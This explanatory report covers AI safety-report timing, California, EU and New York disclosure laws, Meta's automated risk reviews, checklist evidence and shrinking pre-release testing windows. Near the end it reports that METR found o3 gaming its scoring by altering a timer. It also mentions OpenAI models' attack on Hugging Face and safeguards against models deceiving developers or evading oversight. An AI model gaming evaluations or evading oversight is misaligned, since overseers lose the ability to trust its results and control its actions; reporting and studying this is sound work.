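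OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But users in the A/B test also returned more often to HH, so a rise in return visits could mean that a model is more useful or just more flattering.

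## Safety reports published after the model, and the laws that now set a date

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable AI model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model 22 days later. OpenAI and xAI also released models that year without publishing a safety report the same day. No law then required a report at release. By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules linking safety documents to a model's release, and New York's were about to take effect.

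### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had already promised to report on its models. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), critics thought the missing report broke the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and a voluntary code of conduct from October of that year. In 2024 Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul. The White House commitments covered reports on all significant new public releases, but none of these pledges set a deadline for the reports.

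On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google still hadn't published the report a week later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that month that Google considered the March release experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

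There is a reasonable case for delaying the full report on an experimental model. A company releases such a model to collect feedback and expects to change it, so the report might describe a version that lasts only a few weeks. But Google chose the "experimental" label itself, and within days it had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app. The label also didn't change how the model would answer someone asking for dangerous instructions.

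Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, before the model became generally available. The card gave basic information on the model's limitations, safeguards and safety results, but a detailed technical report would come only after the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Google also planned separate reports on tests for dangerous abilities, including one "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

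The longer report followed in late June. Fortune described this as months after the full release, but Google did not label the model generally available until 17 June, and by that measure it roughly kept to the timetable on its model card. The critics have the better argument about which event counts as the release, because the public could already use the March version.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international pledges. In an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI released and TIME first reported, they argued that the March release "sets a dangerous precedent". They asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK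 lawmakers* (2025). Some competitors had published less, but the British politicians probably chose Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London.

Google replied that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This may well be true, but the lawmakers were complaining about publication. Until the report appeared, outsiders had only Google's word that the tests were complete.

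### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it, explaining that the model was "not a frontier model". Two days later it released o3, a more capable reasoning model, together with a system card. Concentrating on the stronger model makes sense if danger comes mainly from new abilities, but a weaker model can still behave worse in ordinary use, for example by giving bad answers to people in distress.

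xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, 42 days later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote soon after the launch that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Like Google's reply to the lawmakers, this was an answer about testing, and it did not explain why xAI had not published the results.

### Why a report is easy to postpone

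Customers can use a model without its safety report, so postponing the report does the company almost no harm on launch day unless managers treat publication as a blocking check. The report depends on the testers, who know the results but may still be testing on the last day if the project runs late. Lawyers and communications staff then have to check the text.

Waiting can make a report better. OpenAI's late card for GPT-4o, for example, covered outside testing that ended after the launch.

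Much of a safety report's value lies in the first weeks after a model's release, when businesses are deciding whether to build on the model and journalists are paying attention. Researchers who notice a missing test can still press for it before millions of people depend on the product. A late report may describe a version the company has already replaced.

If a company can publish its safety report after launch, it also loses a reason to finish its tests before launch, because its testers don't need results until the report is due. Readers may then be unable to tell which results the company had when it decided to launch.

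### What the three sets of rules require

The California law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The European code of practice is voluntary, but it describes one way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. New York's law is the RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The largest models, on terms close to California's |
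| What must exist | A public safety framework, and a public report on each new or substantially modified model | A safety framework, a full risk assessment and a Model Report for the EU's AI Office | A safety framework and a public report, as in California |
| By when | The report before release or at the same time | The framework two weeks before release, the assessment before release and the Model Report by release | The report before release or at the same time |
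| Delay allowed | None for the report | Up to 15 business days for the Model Report | None for the report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI Act duties in force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

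An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes later tuning as well as the original training in the total. For example, a developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would cover the model even though neither stage alone passed the limit.

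Every developer of such a model has to publish basic facts, such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A system card can serve as the report, and a company may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive details.

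If SB 53 had applied in spring 2025, and the models had exceeded its computing threshold, both companies' reasons for delay would have been weaker. The law exempts sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. Google could have claimed this exemption for its experimental release, but the claim would have been hard to defend for a model open to everyone with the app. OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would not have mattered, because the law defines frontier models by computing power. SB 53 is less strict about updates, since each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to need a new report.

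The European rules cover testing in more detail. Companies that sign the code promise to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the Model Report to include the company's reasons for going ahead and, for each relevant test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office receives this report, but companies need not publish it.

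A company may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks. The interim report does not have to include the test results, so the AI Office could receive the company's conclusion three weeks before the evidence for it. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, one day over this limit, although a Model Report requires far more detail than that card.

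New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act's wording on timing, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is the same as California's.

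New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write more rules. The final New York law is narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law.

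### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. A model that only the company's own staff use may never reach that point, even if it is more capable than any model on sale. Internal use also doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, so it doesn't trigger a public report.

California partly fills this gap. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both the RAISE Act and SB 53 also require a company's public framework to cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

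The public can read these frameworks, which describe a company's general approach, but not the summaries of what the company found, which California keeps confidential. California said that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend the law "to expand safeguards".

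### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large companies to follow their own frameworks, so skipping a required safeguard could violate the law.

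In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

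OpenAI also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

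The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta was expanding the office's AI expertise that month, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He later opened an investigation of OpenAI, but it concerned the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

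OpenAI met the legal deadline in this case because it published a system card with the model. But it clarified the disputed rule in that same card, so critics had no chance to challenge its reading before the launch. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, so a company could apparently relax a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the wording afterwards.

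### Whether legal dates change what companies do

For nine models and products, the table compares the date of first public release with the date of the first published safety report. The dates come from the companies' own announcements and documents.

| Model or product | Released | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
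| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Same day |

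Only one of the five releases before the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025 had a safety report on release day, while all four releases afterwards did. Google's change is the most informative because it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview too, but this time published the model card immediately.

These dates do not prove that the law led companies to publish on time. The early rows include the cases that drew the most criticism, which makes the first half of 2025 look worse than a full list would. OpenAI published its o3 card on time with no law requiring it. SB 53 was in force for only the last release in the table. Under the EU code, companies send a report to regulators, so the code cannot directly explain a public card. Companies may have been preparing for SB 53 or trying to avoid the kind of criticism Google had received.

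Companies have kept publishing reports since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is dated 7 October, and the system card for GPT-6.2 was public by 21 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A better test of the laws' effect would include every release by these companies, even models too small for the laws to apply to. If reports on large models came on time while those on small ones stayed late, the law would be a more likely explanation than a general change of habit.

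### Paperwork on time

Even if the laws make companies publish on time, the testing behind the reports may be no better. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have banned some deployments and required audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

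SB 53 also sets no minimum testing time. A company could test a model for a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests, and still comply by summarising the results honestly. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies.

Defenders reply that governments do not yet know which tests to require. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and a detailed rule could be out of date within a year. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policies by letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that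 changes faster than detailed rules can.

Published frameworks and system cards also give critics something to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because it was able to compare the company's framework with its system card. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a company takes a legal risk if it claims to have run a test it skipped, but not if it honestly reports a weak test.

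The reply is therefore more convincing about honesty than about the quality of testing, and it depends on someone checking. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Europe has a similar need. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

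Outsiders who want to check the reports also have trouble comparing them, because laboratories often run different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings. After four companies released models in the same week of September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that most models came with some kind of safety or test document but that the evidence was hard to compare.

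Three proposals in the US Congress would add government checks before AI models are released. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of them had become law by 4 December 2026.

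## Meta's automated risk reviews and the limits of checklists

The laws on safety reports let companies decide how carefully to check a product before release. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to have its staff review the risks of new features. In spring 2025 it began handing most of these reviews to an AI system that works from a questionnaire the product team fills in.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported the change for NPR, the American public radio network. They relied on internal documents and on current and former employees, some unnamed. The case has no single launch date. Product teams are under pressure because Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products.

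### When reviewers could hold back a feature

Meta's reviewers asked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Product teams could not release the feature to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that this agreement had made privacy reviews mandatory.

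The FTC issued a more detailed order in 2020. According to *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, Meta must assess the privacy and security risks of every new or modified product that uses consumers' data. It must also document its safeguards and keep records for the FTC or an independent assessor. The duties EPIC lists do not specify whether a person must make the assessment. They also concern personal data, so they probably do less to protect reviews of other harms, such as violent content.

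### The questionnaire and the instant decision

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team answers questions about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them.

| Step | Earlier process | New process in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risks | Human reviewers | The AI system, from the team's answers |
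| Confirming that the product is ready | Human reviewers approve the release | The product team verifies that it has met the requirements |
| Human review | Happens by default | Happens if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, and the team makes that call |

The requirements can still delay a launch, but the team that wants to launch decides whether it has met them. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing the technology publication The Information, adds that privacy teams might lose their authority over launch delays.

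Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the system's decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Most changes to an app are probably minor, so 90% of them could be low-risk. But the documents show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Those subjects are hard to call low-risk, though a small change within one might be.

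Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought the company could streamline its reviews but that too much automation would lower their quality. He told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

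### Staff cuts and later failures

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, which relays a Business Insider report. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, told staff that "we don't need as many roles" because of better automation and technical controls. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy. If everyone who lost a job was in that group, the cut was about 3%. It would have been a much larger share of the people who did reviews by hand, but Meta has not published how many there were.

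Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described the system again the following March. By then the AI filled in parts of the forms and scanned product proposals for problems during development. Protti wrote that in most cases it does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy, which sounds like more human involvement than NPR had described. But Protti also wanted manual work to be "the fallback — not the default", so experts may check only a sample of decisions.

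Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May 2026 and called off plans for another round in November, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The same investigation, summarised in Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, found that technical and security incidents had risen by 40% and the time employees spent on them by 70%. These figures concern Meta's wider use of AI agents. The increases could reflect a decline in the quality of reviews, but they could also result from more software changes or less reliable tools.

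Around the same time, it came to light that hackers could take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's customer service chatbot to reset the password. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported from internal documents that the hackers breached 20,000 of the accounts they attacked, exposing details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Meta said that some internal checks had failed, that the AI agent was not to blame, and that the company had fixed the cause. It paused one experiment and left its other AI support products running.

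A pre-launch review should have checked whether the chatbot could reset a stranger's password. But no public evidence shows how Meta reviewed this tool, so the case doesn't show that the automated system failed. Human reviewers may have approved the tool, or a later change may have introduced the fault.

### How a form can replace judgement

Suppose a team has promised to release, by Friday, a map showing people which of their friends are nearby. (The example and the form's question are invented.) The form asks whether the feature collects new personal data. The app already has everyone's location, so the team truthfully answers no. When a question is ambiguous, the team has a reason to choose the reading that avoids a delay, so even truthful answers can make the risk look smaller than it is.

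The team also answers no to the form's questions about whether the feature shares data with other companies and whether it is aimed at children. Whoever wrote the questions was thinking of past harms, and none of the questions covers a violent former partner who is still on a user's friends list. A human reviewer who talked to the team might have thought of this risk, but might also have missed it if they were tired and had 30 other features to review.

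The system approves the map, and the team records that its review is complete. Managers can easily track how many reviews are completed and how long each one takes, but not the harms a good reviewer would have foreseen. The process gets faster and its completion rate rises, while its quality may be falling. Regulators who check records have a similar problem. Because no person looked at the map, nobody adds a question about former partners until somebody has been hurt.

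Checklist compliance can develop this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Microsoft's Final Security Review also started with a questionnaire, but its reviewers then tested the team's description of the product.

AI could do some of this too. If Meta's system reads the design documents and the code, it depends less on what the team chooses to write. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety* objects that a risk assessment takes several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. That describes the job well but doesn't show that software can't do it. A current language model could probably identify the risk from a violent former partner if asked how people might abuse the map. The bigger weakness is that the team with the deadline decides whether a person looks at the system's answer.

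### What practitioners want from a checklist

The best-known study of checklists in AI development is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020), which involved 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The study began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with unfairness in their systems, such as a hiring tool that favours one group. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist covering six stages of a product's life, with 6 to 14 items for each. In two rounds of workshops, 38 participants then criticised the items, marked which would be easy or difficult, and discussed what would stop their teams from using the list.

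Work on fairness was improvised and depended on a few passionate individuals. Practitioners thought a checklist could give those people formal backing if it fitted the team's existing work and the organisation supported it. A company could therefore use the same checklist to support an employee's objection or as a substitute for it.

Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues looked at used yes-or-no questions, which they thought made complex decisions look like a "deceptively simple compliance process". They preferred the way structural engineering uses checklists, to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including ones nobody had foreseen. For the map, such a list would include an item like "discuss with a domestic violence specialist how someone could misuse this".

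A list written for every product may also be too general for a particular team. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, points out that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail that a team needs. CISA's Secure by Design pledge had the same problem because it set a single list of goals for very different companies.

The 2020 study shows what practitioners expected to help. It did not measure whether products became fairer when teams used the checklist, and people who spend 90 minutes in a workshop on fairness probably care about it more than most of their colleagues. Surgery is the best place to look for evidence of how checklists affect outcomes.

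### Two surgical studies with opposite results

The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in 2009. Haynes and colleagues (*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, 2009) followed patients at a diverse group of hospitals before and after they adopted it, and found large improvements. A policy then encouraged every hospital in Ontario, Canada, to use such a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014) asked all the province's acute care hospitals when they had started using one and compared health records from the three months before and after. They found no significant improvement.

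| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hospitals taking part in a study | 101 hospitals across Ontario |
| Data | Researchers followed patients as the study went on | Administrative records, examined afterwards |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | About 0.65%, not a significant change |

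The figures on deaths in the first study and complications in the second come from Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. NEJM Journal Watch gives the Ontario death rate before the checklist, and the rate afterwards is calculated by applying the 8.5% fall reported in *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*.

The Ontario study almost certainly had enough patients to detect a fall in deaths as large as the one in the first study. Urbach and colleagues had records of 106,370 operations after the change. At the old death rate, about 755 of those patients would have died, and a fall as large as the first study's would have prevented about 350 of these deaths. The fall they found amounts to about 64 deaths, which is small enough to be due to chance.

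Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right:

- **Hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.** Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* relays his doubts about how fully hospitals had complied.
- **The first hospitals may have changed more than their paperwork.** Their results improved even though teams did not complete every item, and Patient Safety Solutions describes a debate over whether the list or a change in culture deserved the credit.
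- **Ontario had less room to improve.** Its complication rate was already about a third of the other hospitals' rate, although administrative records may also miss complications that a researcher would notice.
- **The first study may have overstated the benefit.** It compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes could have helped, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care.

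Later research has not settled the matter. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found inconsistent improvement. The cardiac surgery study cites an Australian study, covering about five years, in which deaths fell by 23.3%, a figure between the other two results. Three months may have been too short for Ontario's hospitals to learn to use the checklist well.

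The surgical evidence applies only partly to software. Most items on a surgical checklist are known actions that take minutes, such as confirming the patient's identity. Hospitals also count deaths the same way for every operation. A software review has to look for harms that may be new, may take years to appear and may affect people who never used the product. A fixed list is therefore less likely to work in software, and its failure is harder to notice. In both fields, though, a high completion rate is poor evidence that a checklist has reduced harm, especially when the people filling it in report their own compliance.

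### The case for automated review

Meta does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI because its staff have limited time. She added that people still need to check the systems.

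Faster risk reviews can improve safety as well as shorten the wait for a launch. If software finds a problem while engineers are still writing the code, they have months to redesign the feature, whereas a reviewer who finds it in the last week may only be able to ask for a warning label. Automated checks can also continue after release and take account of new laws, which matters to a company that must follow hundreds of data protection laws worldwide.

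Consistency is another advantage of automated review. Two reviewers may judge the same feature differently, and a product team may learn which one is easier to persuade. Software that applies one standard removes that opportunity, but if the standard omits a risk, the software will miss it in every product.

The strongest argument for automating reviews is that it frees experts for the hard cases. If Meta did 20,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, the same reviewers could spend up to ten times as long on each of the remaining 2,000. The gain would be smaller in practice because the easy reviews probably took less time. If Meta halved the number of reviewers, the time available for each hard case would also halve. The benefit depends on how many experts Meta keeps and whether the hard cases reach them.

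### What data would show whether it works

Protti reports that the results are "clear" but gives no error rates. Meta has published such figures for its automated content moderation. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta responded to employees' complaints about that system by saying that in tests the newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Meta could publish similar figures for its risk reviews.

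The most direct test would be to have the AI system and human reviewers assess the same random sample of projects without access to each other's answers, then have independent experts judge which serious risks each missed. The sample would have to include projects the system rated low-risk, because no person normally sees those.

Meta's audits may already do something like this, but their sample size matters. In the example above, the system handles 18,000 reviews a year on its own. If it wrongly approves 0.5% of them, 90 risky features go out each year. Auditors who recheck a random 5% would expect to find four or five. That might be enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 85 risky features would still reach users unnoticed.

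Meta could also publish how often reviews delayed or changed a launch before and after the switch, and how often product teams asked for a human review, particularly in the last weeks before a planned release. If teams asked less often as the date approached, this would suggest deadlines were affecting their choice.

According to an internal announcement seen by NPR, decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. If people there still review the features that the automated system approves elsewhere, Meta could test the system by counting how often they find a serious risk that it missed.

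## How long testers get: from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

Meta automated its easy reviews partly to give experts more time for the hard ones. Companies that build the most powerful AI models have also automated much of their testing, but some outside evaluators now get only days with a model before its release. Testers reportedly had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent three working days testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

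### Published testing windows

A company's own staff can test a model throughout training, but outside evaluators have to wait until the company gives them access. These evaluators often get a snapshot, a version saved during training, instead of the final model.

The table covers outside evaluators only. The blogger miclchen collected many of the dates from system cards and evaluators' reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results.

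| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Up to six months, according to an unnamed source | Early versions |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Unspecified pre-release version |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier version |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier versions |
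| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release versions, the first four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Unspecified pre-release version |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Unspecified pre-release version |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Early version |
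| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's summary | Final version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before release, according to unnamed sources | None |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

These windows shrank unevenly. The largest drop came between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from six days to three weeks before falling to two weeks. Companies disclose only some windows, so the overall trend could be different. Evaluators may spend only part of a window attacking the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red teaming.

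GPT-5 came closest to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it had to deliver preliminary results by 1 August.

It is easier to find out who tested the main releases of late 2026 than how long the testing lasted. METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested the OpenAI model.

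Testing an early version can still give useful results. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model. But someone has to check this for each model, which also takes time.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model being tested as o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. One current tester called the approach "reckless".

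According to a source cited by Windows Central, GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A team with a week would probably have missed them, unless it happened to start with the right tests.

OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automated tools save time because they can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, and GPT-4's testers probably spent part of their six months working out what to ask. But these tools help much less with a danger that nobody has written a test for.

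Some researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI's system card for o3 shows that the company assessed biological risk and gave the British and American government institutes early access to do the same, so the disagreement is about how thorough the tests were.

METR, which tested o3, made a similar complaint publicly. It wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). METR expected that more effort would bring higher scores, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

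Even so, METR found a serious fault in o3, which tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but could not rule this out from the model's answers alone.

### Why evaluators depend on the companies

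By July 2026, evaluators were complaining about the whole industry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had far less time to test models before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Evaluators often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

Tests had also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

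Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access as dependent on developers' discretion and rarely available more than a few weeks before launch.

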